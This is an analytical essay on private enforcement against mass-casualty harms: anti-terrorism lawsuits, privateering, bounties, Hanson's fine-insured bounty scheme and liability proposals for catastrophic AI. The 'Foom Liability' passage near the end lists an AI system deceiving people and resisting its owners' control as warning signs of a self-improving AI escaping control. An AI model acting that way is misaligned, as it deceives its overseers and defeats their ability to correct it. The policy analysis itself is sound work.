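In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act over President Obama's veto. The act allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to a person who commits an act of international terrorism, if a group on the US terrorism list committed, planned or authorised the attack. It also makes it easier to sue foreign governments. Obama warned that other countries might respond by letting their citizens sue the United States.

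The Supreme Court limited the first part of the law in Twitter v. Taamneh in 2023. The family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that a defendant must have taken a conscious and culpable part in the wrongdoing. It found that the companies had offered the same service to everyone, and that failing to remove terrorists diligently enough was too remote from the attack to make them liable.

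Lower courts have since drawn the line in different places, partly because the facts differ. In August 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that three global banks had indirectly funded attacks in Afghanistan, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks*. ABA Banking Journal (2025) explained that it was not enough to say the banks had helped money launderers who in turn supported the terrorists. In March 2026 a New York court ruled for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Harkness and Linken (2026) concluded in *Binance Win Shows Constraints On Anti-Terrorism Act Claims* that victims must describe a concrete link between the defendant and the attack that hurt them.

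Victims of the Iraqi militia Jaysh al-Mahdi have fared better in a case about medical supplies. They accused 21 companies, including units of AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, of making payments that reached the militia. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, had allowed the case, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of the Twitter ruling. According to Bloomberg Government's *Drugmakers Must Face Claims They Aided Iraqi Terrorist Group* (2026), the appeals court let the claims proceed again in January 2026 because the victims had plausibly alleged that the companies knowingly took part. No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

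An AI company that sold the same chatbot to everyone would probably be in Twitter's position if a terrorist used it to plan an attack. The case against the company would be stronger if its staff had noticed the plan and kept serving him. The Act would not cover an attack like the Palm Springs bombing, which an American carried out in his own country with no foreign group behind him, though victims might sue under ordinary state law.

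Mass killing also makes more defendants judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, 100 deaths would bankrupt a biotechnology company worth $1 billion. The company would lose no more if 100,000 people died, so the threat of being sued gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

The suits are slow as well. Between 2001 and 2004, attacks in and around Jerusalem killed 33 people and wounded hundreds. American victims sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority in 2004 and won $656 million in 2015, but an appeals court threw out the verdict. Congress changed the law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the change. Chief Justice John Roberts described the law as part of an effort to "halt, deter, and disrupt" terrorism, according to The Algemeiner's *US Supreme Court Upholds Law on Suing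 Palestinian Authorities Over Terror Attacks*. The appeals court reinstated the award in March 2026, and in August Justice Sonia Sotomayor refused to pause it, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't halt $656M judgment against the PLO and Palestinian Authority* (2026).

Yasser Arafat, who led both organisations during the attacks, died in 2004. A leader in his position has little reason to fear a judgment that his successors may have to pay 20 years later. The Palestinian Authority told the court that paying could destabilise public services in the West Bank, so people who had nothing to do with the attacks may bear much of the burden. The suits against alleged sponsors of the September 11 attacks have taken even longer, and Law360's *25 Years After 9/11, Legal Battles Drag On* describes them as still unresolved.

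Companies that expect to be in business for decades have more reason to pay attention to these lawsuits. Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026) advises corporations with substantial foreign business to assess their exposure, although plaintiffs had filed comparatively few new suits by May. That advice suggests the law influences banks and suppliers. However, there is no estimate comparable to Leder-Luis's for the number of attacks the law has prevented, and a group that loses access to one bank may find another.

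### Letters of marque

Governments have also licensed private people to use force. A letter of marque let a private shipowner, known as a privateer, capture enemy ships in wartime. He took each captured ship to a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. If it was, he and his crew shared the proceeds, and if not, the owner could get the ship back. In the War of 1812, the United States made privateers post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a crew of more than 150, which they could lose by breaking the rules. American privateers captured well over a thousand British ships at little cost to the government.

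The European powers agreed to abolish privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856, after the Crimean War. Britain had the largest merchant fleet and so the most to lose from privateers, and steam warships were making converted merchant ships less useful. The United States refused to sign because it had a small navy and wanted a broader ban on seizing private property at sea. It has not used privateers since 1815, though Congress still has the constitutional power to license them through letters of marque.

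Several members of Congress have proposed using that power again. Ron Paul introduced a bill in October 2001 to license private forces to hunt those behind the September 11 attacks. In 2025 Representative Tim Burchett and Senator Mike Lee introduced bills to do the same against drug cartels. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, also from 2025, would let the president license private operators to go after foreign cybercriminals and seize their property. The operators would have to post a bond, as privateers did.

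The White House's national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. But a strategy cannot change the law that forbids companies to break into other people's computers, even to recover stolen data. None of the 2025 bills had passed either house of Congress by then.

Companies can already act against attackers with a court's permission. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an order that let it disable servers behind Trickbot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. A judge had to see the evidence before Microsoft acted, whereas a privateer went to the prize court only after the capture. Reviewing the evidence first matters more online than at sea. A wrongly captured merchant ship could be released, but a company that disables a hospital's computers because an attacker was working through them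 may kill patients before any court hears about it.

Privateering also requires a target with something worth capturing. Cartels and online fraudsters have money to seize, but anyone hunting a small group with a pathogen would need to be offered a bounty. The hunters would then end up holding the weapon. No government would want a private company to keep a captured pathogen, and a company that broke into a terrorist's computer to delete a stolen AI model could easily make a copy first. Soldiers and police could do the same, but a government can search them afterwards and usually knows where to find them.

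### Innocent captives and unwanted wars

In Afghanistan after 2001, American aircraft dropped leaflets promising large sums for captured Taliban and al-Qaeda members. Suppose the reward was $5,000 and interrogators sent home four of every five innocent captives without paying the captor. Handing over an innocent man would still have earned $1,000 on average, several times what most Afghans made in a year.

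In 2006 Mark and Joshua Denbeaux, lawyers for two of the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, published a study of the Pentagon's own records on 517 detainees. They reported that American forces had captured only 5 percent of them, and that Pakistan or the Afghan Northern Alliance had captured 86 percent and handed them over while the United States was offering these bounties. The figures show how much the United States relied on captors whose evidence it could not easily check, but not how many captives were innocent or how many were handed over because of the reward. Paying only after a conviction would help, as would Becker and Stigler's rule that an unsuccessful enforcer pays the accused person's costs, though that rule would be hard to apply to a militia.

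Some private hunters operate without a licence. In July 2004 Afghan police raided a house in Kabul where an American, Jonathan Idema, was holding eight Afghans in a private prison while hunting for terrorists. An Afghan court sent him to prison. International troops had helped him with several raids because they mistook him for an American official, which shows how a freelance operation can use a government's authority without following its rules.

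Foreign governments may make the same mistake or pretend to. In May 2020 a small force organised by Silvercorp, a Florida security company, landed in Venezuela to capture President Nicolás Maduro. The United States had offered $15 million for information leading to his arrest. Venezuelan forces killed several of the men and captured others, including two former American soldiers. Maduro blamed the US government, which denied any direct involvement. A similar danger arose in 1793, when the French envoy Edmond-Charles Genêt recruited privateers in American ports to attack British ships, which threatened to draw the neutral United States into a war with Britain. President Washington asked France to recall him.

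A licence would make this worse in one respect, because the government that issued it could no longer deny responsibility. It would also let a company that bears little of the risk decide whether to attack. Suppose a company can earn 5 million by attacking a gang's servers in Russia, with a 0.1 percent chance of setting off a conflict that does 100 billion of damage. The expected damage is 100 million, or 20 times the company's gain. A bond of 10 million, forfeited if the attack set off a conflict, would add only 10,000 to the company's expected costs, so it would still attack. The government could require its approval for each target, but the company would then be little more than a contractor.

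Even contractors can be hard to hold to account. In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, a company protecting American diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. An occupation-era order shielded the guards from Iraqi courts. An American judge threw out the first charges in 2009 because prosecutors had misused the guards' statements. Juries later convicted four of the guards, but President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Soldiers sometimes escape punishment too, but their chain of command can discipline them without a trial.

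### Philanthropic money

Private donors can also fund security measures other than bounties or hired force. In August 2002, a convoy and a plane took 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a research institute at Vinca, near Belgrade, to Russia. The US government paid for the move, but the Yugoslav authorities also wanted help with the institute's decaying spent fuel, and American officials had no legal authority to pay for that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a charity that the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn had founded the year before, promised $5 million for the clean-up, and Yugoslavia agreed to release the uranium.

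This was prevention, and it avoided most of the problems of private force. NTI never handled the uranium, and the governments concerned and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed to the plan. The charity's advantage was that it could pay for useful work that American law did not let officials fund. In 2004 the United States set up a programme to remove such material from research reactors around the world, which reduced the need for charitable funding.

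In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) for a reserve of reactor fuel under international control, on condition that governments added $100 million. The reserve would give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Governments provided the money, and the fuel arrived at a storage site in Kazakhstan in 2019. In 2024 NTI helped launch a separate organisation in Geneva that develops tools for DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

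Private money can also help identify attackers. In 2018 two men using false names poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Bellingcat, a group of investigators funded largely by grants and donations, used leaked Russian records to identify them as military intelligence officers, and British police later confirmed both names. Bellingcat published much of its evidence so others could check it. But investigators who rely on leaks can be fed false ones, and nobody outside the group can order it to take or drop a case.

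Philanthropists don't answer to voters or customers, so they can fund work that is unprofitable and wins no votes, but they can also stop at any time. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risks, decided to leave the field, and the organisations it had supported had to look for money elsewhere.

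## The proposal for bounties paid out of insured fines

Private enforcement of laws against mass killing lacks a dependable source of money, since offenders can rarely pay a large fine and donors can stop giving. Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounty (FIB) system would get the money from insurers. Everyone would carry insurance to cover fines for any crime they commit, and part of each fine would go to whoever proved the crime. Hanson designed the system for crime in general, and other writers have adapted it to AI and engineered pathogens.

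### How the scheme works

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (2018), Hanson proposes that the state decide which acts are crimes, the courts decide who is guilty, and private parties do almost everything else.

Everyone would first have to buy insurance that covers at least a few million dollars in fines. In his lecture slides *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson suggests enough cover to pay perhaps 99 percent of fines in full, and would let an insurer drop a client only at a renewal date known beforehand. Going without insurance would be the only crime the state punished with something other than a fine, and the punishment would be severe enough to make it rare.

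The insurer and the client would then agree on terms. *Who Vouches For You?*, a short version of the proposal, lists some possible ones. A client could lower his premium by accepting a curfew or an ankle bracelet, or by letting the insurer read his email. He could agree to go to prison or into exile if a court convicted him. He could also share liability with friends, so that all of them would suffer if one offended.

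Competing bounty hunters would investigate crimes at their own expense, and the first to convince a court would collect the bounty. If the offender could not pay his fine, the insurer would pay it and then punish him as their contract allowed. Hunters could also pursue police officers and one another. Hanson expects this to end the "blue wall of silence", the police habit of covering up for colleagues.

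The scheme is attractive for mass-casualty weapons because it seems to solve the problem of offenders who can't pay their fines. A laboratory technician with $40,000 in savings can't pay a fine of $5 million, but his insurer can. This gives bounty hunters a reason to look for him and his insurer a reason to monitor him.

### Setting the fine

Hanson's rule for the size of the fine appears in a follow-up post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*:

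fine = harm ÷ chance of being caught + enforcement costs

Suppose an illegal sale of a dangerous pathogen causes $2 million of expected harm because a few buyers would use the pathogen. Hunters catch half of the sellers and spend $500,000 on each conviction. The fine is 2 ÷ 0.5 + 0.5 = $4.5 million. A seller has an even chance of paying it, so he expects to lose $2.25 million, which equals the harm plus the average enforcement cost per sale.

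Someone who would earn $1 million from the sale is deterred, but someone who would earn $3 million goes ahead. By design, the rule makes an offender bear the cost his crime imposes on others and leaves the choice to him. That may be sensible for pollution, but few people would want to sell anyone the right to endanger thousands of lives. To stop the second seller, the fine would have to exceed $6 million, whatever the harm.

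Insurers would use the same figures to set premiums. If one technician in 1,000 makes an illegal sale each year, the insurer expects to pay 0.001 × 0.5 × $4.5 million = $2,250 per client per year. A freezer that records who opens it might cost $300 a year per client and halve illegal sales. This would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $1,125 per client, so it could offer a discount to clients who accepted the freezer.

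The government would set the bounty separately from the fine, and Hanson would make it smaller, whereas Becker and Stigler would have given the enforcer the whole fine. He expects competition to push hunters' average costs up to about the level of the bounty, and the fine has to cover both those costs and the harm. An offender who quickly turned himself in would pay less, because nobody would collect a bounty.

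### Fines on dangerous preparation

A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurers, and extinction would leave no court to impose a fine. Writers who apply Hanson's idea to such dangers therefore want to fine people for dangerous preparations. A post on the internet forum LessWrong described a hypothetical $1,000 fine in Arkansas for anyone who advanced AI, with the money going to whoever turned them in. The amount was only for illustration and, according to the post, far too low.

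Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea, has since developed a fuller version, which would impose huge fines for activities such as training a new frontier AI model or trying to create a more dangerous pathogen in a laboratory. Anyone in the world could earn the bounty by supplying evidence that led to a conviction. The proposal covers only threats of extinction, on the grounds that full enforcement is too harsh for everyday offences, where people value discretion and the occasional warning.

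Extinction Bounties also departs from Hanson on insurance. Its *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* leaves open whether the law should require cover, and proposes jail for offenders who run out of money. Jail may deter a well-paid researcher, but it provides no money for the bounty, so without compulsory insurance, hunters would have little reason to pursue a poor offender, who may be just as dangerous as a rich one.

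Supporters expect the scheme to work best against large projects. Training an advanced AI model takes many chips and many specialists, any of whom might inform. A bounty would be paid for each person convicted, so a member of a team of 50 could earn a fortune by reporting the other 49. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* cites Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, who received about $266 million after the company settled a case over alleged payments to doctors. However, Bawduniak spent seven years collecting evidence, which would be much too slow for a weapons plot.

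Insurers could also act on suspicions too weak for a court to convict on. Suppose a rumour raises the chance that a technician is selling pathogens from 0.1 to 1 percent. His insurer's expected payout would rise from $2,250 to $22,500, so it might raise his premium or ask to inspect his laboratory. According to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*, bounty hunters would notice if the insurer dropped him. This is the scheme's most original feature and perhaps its most useful, because it could alert someone to a plot early. But 99 of every 100 people under that degree of suspicion would be innocent, and some would lose their jobs because of a rumour.

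### Hush money

A hunter who finds evidence can take a bribe to keep quiet instead of going to court. In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a laboratory secretly trains a dangerous AI model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million. If the laboratory pays the hunter $15 million to keep quiet, he gets $5 million more than the bounty and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any bribe between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off.

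A bounty hunter might take a bribe to stay silent about an offender. Hanson calls this bounty-hunter blackmail, and thinks it would be difficult. The hunter might be bluffing, or recording the conversation to get more evidence. He could take the money and come back for more. Paying him also wouldn't silence other hunters.

Suppose each rival hunter has a 30 percent chance of finding the same evidence independently. With two rivals, a laboratory that bribes the first hunter still has a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.7²) of paying the fine. His silence is then worth up to $24.5 million, so the $15 million bribe still makes sense. With five rivals, his silence is worth only $8.4 million (0.7⁵ × $50 million), which is less than the bounty, so there is no deal. Competition should therefore prevent most bribes by large laboratories that many hunters are watching. It would do little when the only person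 who knows about a small group's plot is the one asking for money.

Where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban these deals and most other contact between hunters and insurers. The ban would make hunters less useful for prevention, because a hunter who saw someone preparing a crime could no longer sell a warning to that person's insurer and might instead wait for the crime and collect the bounty. Hanson would accept this and leave prevention to the insurers. The loss is smaller if the crime is itself a form of preparation, such as illegal training, because a hunter who waits for it to begin can still report it before anyone dies.

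The ban would also be hard to enforce against amateurs, such as a colleague who finds evidence by chance. Hanson might not even want to stop them, because they waste few resources looking for crimes. Tolerating them is reasonable for theft, where paying a blackmailer is a kind of punishment, but a plotter who pays a colleague to keep quiet about a pathogen still has it.

Insurers too could take money to keep evidence secret. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* illustrates the scheme with a story about an insurer that buys evidence against a careless company. The story ends with a rumour that the insurer's staff secretly sold the evidence to the company's founder at a large profit.

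Raising the bounty would leave less room for bribes but encourage fraud. An offender could have a friend report him and share the money. Suppose the insurer pays the whole $50 million fine, and the offender loses only $2 million under its contract. He and his friend would make $8 million from a $10 million bounty and $43 million from a $45 million one. The insurer would have to threaten its clients with something worse than losing money, such as the prison terms that Hanson's contracts allow, which would bring prison back as a private punishment.

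### False accusations and vague offences

To discourage baseless accusations, Extinction Bounties relies mainly on paying hunters only after a conviction, which is not enough when bounties are this large. If a case costs $200,000 to bring and the bounty is $10 million, a hunter profits on average from any case with more than a 2 percent chance of success. If he also had to pay the accused $1 million whenever he lost, he would need a chance of about 11 percent to break even. A larger penalty would prevent more weak cases, but also some strong ones brought by honest people who couldn't afford to lose.

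Hanson would keep courts sceptical, treat faking evidence as a major crime and make bounty hunters pay for any harm they caused. But he suggests that courts might manage with fewer juries and a lower standard of proof, because people would have less reason to fear collusion between judges and enforcers. That seems unwise when a conviction is worth millions to the accuser, given that the MacDaniel gang set up young men for far smaller rewards.

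Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* recommends leaving the offence "a little fuzzy", so that using today's AI models would be allowed but training a more powerful one would probably bring a fine. This vagueness creates another problem, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

Vagueness would also discourage useful work. Safety researchers sometimes train models to behave badly so they can study the behaviour, and vaccine researchers grow dangerous pathogens. If a researcher thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a court would count her project as an offence and fine her $50 million, her expected fine is $1 million. An insurer that agreed with her estimate would charge at least that much, so she would probably drop the project. Extinction Bounties admits that its scheme could frighten people away from AI safety research.

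A list of specific offences would reduce this danger. It might include keeping certain pathogens without a licence, or training a model above a stated size without an inspection. People would look for ways around the list, but legislators could add to it. Hunters would also be more useful against such offences than against frontier AI in general, because the leading developers announce their new models and can be found without a hunter. Stopping those developers would take a government willing to ban the work.

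### Offenders in other countries

If only a few countries adopted the scheme, dangerous projects could move elsewhere. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes a treaty or, failing that, a coalition of countries such as the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. As a last resort, the United States could apply its law to foreigners who do business with Americans, as it already does with its law against bribing foreign officials.

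Extinction Bounties argues that this would be very unlikely to start a war, because it would affect only a few thousand leading researchers. But who employs the researchers matters more than how many there are, since a government that considered AI vital to its power could pay their fines or keep them at home. Extinction Bounties also suggests that insurance would guarantee payment even by state actors, but no court could make a foreign government's laboratory buy a policy.

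The LessWrong post also suggested, apparently half in jest, that large bounties might lead people to bring outsiders into a state with such a law in order to collect. Something similar has happened with bail. In 1981 two American bounty hunters seized Sidney Jaffe, a Florida land developer who had missed his trial, outside his home in Toronto and took him back to Florida. Canada protested, and the United States later extradited the two men to Canada, where a court convicted them of kidnapping. Canada is a close ally, but if a hunter seized a weapons scientist from a hostile nuclear power, its government might blame whoever had offered the bounty and retaliate. Any such law should bar payment for people brought in by force.

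### Fines larger than all insurance

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies Hanson's rule to the risk of extinction. US agencies mostly value a life at $7 million to $14 million when they judge safety rules. At $10 million each, the lives of the world's 8.2 billion people are worth $82,000 trillion. An act with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone therefore causes $8.2 trillion in expected harm. If hunters caught half of the offenders, the rule would double the fine to $16.4 trillion, before adding enforcement costs.

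No insurer could pay such a fine. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Americans buy roughly two-fifths of the world's property and casualty insurance, so the world total is probably below $3 trillion. Even the undoubled fine would be almost three times that, and insurers need their surplus to back existing policies on homes, cars and factories. Trout estimates that no single company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. By the same arithmetic, $20 billion would pay for the expected harm of an act with about a 1 in 4 million chance of causing extinction.

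Extinction Bounties accepts that nobody could impose such fines. It suggests $1 million instead, which hunters could claim for each person on each day that the offence continued. A laboratory with 1,000 staff would then owe $365 billion after a year. The fine would no longer reflect the harm, as Hanson's rule requires, and would only have to exceed what the offender expects to gain. A talented graduate with other good career options would probably stay away from such a laboratory. The prospect of repeated fines would not deter someone planning a single attack that he did not expect to survive.

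### Paying for a disaster in advance

The judgment-proof problem also affects careless companies. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion. The precaution would reduce the expected damage to society by 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million, and the company has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion.

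A disaster on this scale is plausible. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. Trout found that the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion liability but that many AI start-ups probably could not. Even Anthropic, which is about to sell shares to the public, has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

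The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who described the judgment-proof problem in Noema, would make companies pay before the worst happens. On the podcast AXRP, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he proposed letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the greater disaster the company risked. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage, and the court finds that the same conduct had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The court would add $1 billion, which a large company could pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

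Weil's approach works only for disasters that give some warning. An AI system that is hard to control may well cause smaller accidents first, but a careful group with a pathogen may do no damage until it releases the pathogen. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened.

Hanson offered a formula to avoid that estimate in *Foom Liability*, a post about AI that suddenly improves itself and escapes control. The damages would be

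D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to it, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose. The signs include deliberate deception and an AI system's resistance to its owners' control. If M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 2, an accident with five signs would cost the owner $352 million and one with all eight about $2.8 billion. The formula would make the law more predictable. But choosing M and F amounts to guessing how close such accidents come to catastrophe, so lawmakers would be making the estimate instead of the courts. Hanson would also make insurance compulsory. A LessWrong post in support, *foom liability*, wants the most ambitious AI laboratories to carry cover for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and only the bottom of that range is below Trout's ceiling.

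Friedman would make the other AI companies pay whatever the responsible one could not, in proportion to how risky each was. In the earlier example, the $1 trillion disaster would leave $950 billion unpaid, and a rival with 10 percent of the industry's measured risk would owe $95 billion. Rivals would then have a strong reason to check one another's safety, and they know more about AI than most regulators do. To stop a company from taking risks at its rivals' expense, Friedman would normally make it spend everything it had first. Even so, the whole industry could not pay for the damage from another pandemic.

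Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up cash and receive interest, but lose some or all of the cash if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists these bonds among the possible ways to cover the worst AI risks, along with government guarantees and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers. Bonds could help compensate victims, but they would not deter anyone unless the company paid more interest when it took more risk. Investors might also hesitate to cover a pandemic that would hurt their other holdings too.

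A company could instead post collateral, money that it hands over before starting dangerous work and loses if it breaks the rules. Nobody would have to collect a fine from the company afterwards, and a bounty hunter could be sure of his reward. If a company deposited $5 billion that could have earned 5 percent elsewhere, it would give up $250 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but most universities could not, and a terrorist would not post collateral at all.

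A more radical idea is "apocalypse insurance", under which AI companies would pay the public in advance for putting everyone at risk. A commenter on *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* started from forecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100. He valued the world at 20 times its annual output and calculated that the industry would owe about $100 billion a year. Another commenter objected that a policy that pays out in advance isn't insurance. It is closer to a tax, and its size would depend on a probability that experts put anywhere from almost zero to more than half.

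Trout doubts that limited wealth is the main problem. Trout doesn't expect that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The race for customers and the founders' overconfidence may matter more. If so, making sure companies can pay would compensate victims but do less to prevent disasters than it does in the simple model.

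### People whom no fine would frighten

Insurers could sometimes stop a person who did not care about fines, because monitoring does not depend on his fearing them. An insurer that required locked freezers and two-person access might prevent a theft by someone who expected to die in the attack. Under Hanson's compulsory version, a plotter would have to accept the insurer's conditions or draw attention by having no insurance, whereas under a voluntary version he could avoid those conditions by not buying insurance.

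Insurers have improved safety in other fields. *Extinction Bounties* gives the example of aviation, where insurers refused to cover airlines that did not meet standards for maintenance and training. But airlines want to avoid crashes, whereas a plotter wants the disaster to happen. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness among the conditions for insurability, and a deliberate attack is not random. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, think that covering chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI will require purpose-built institutions. Insurers are also becoming more cautious about AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that the US government should counter this trend.

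An insurer would not always want to know what its client was doing. It loses money when a court convicts him, so it might prefer to keep no records that a bounty hunter could use. A reader of *Who Vouches For You?* raised this objection and compared such insurers to companies that routinely destroy old documents. Hanson answers that fines should be higher for clients who choose more privacy, since they are harder to catch. To find out how much higher, he would occasionally make a randomly chosen region give up its privacy and use betting markets to estimate the effect on crime. That might work for burglary, but mass killings are too rare for anyone to measure the effect.

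The size of the fine also limits how much monitoring an insurer would pay for. Suppose a million people are able to carry out an attack, and five of them try each year, whatever the punishment. If the fine is $50 million and bounty hunters prove half of the cases, the insurer expects to pay 0.000005 × 0.5 × $50 million = $125 per client each year, and would spend no more than that on monitoring each client. If each attack would kill 10,000 people and a life is valued at $10 million, society could justify spending up to $500,000 per client each year to prevent all five attacks.

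If only 1,000 people had access to the dangerous material and one of them was a plotter, the insurer's expected payout would rise to $25,000 per client. That would pay for locks, access records and regular inspections. But with so few people to watch, a government could require the same precautions as a condition of their licences, without waiting for an insurance market to develop.
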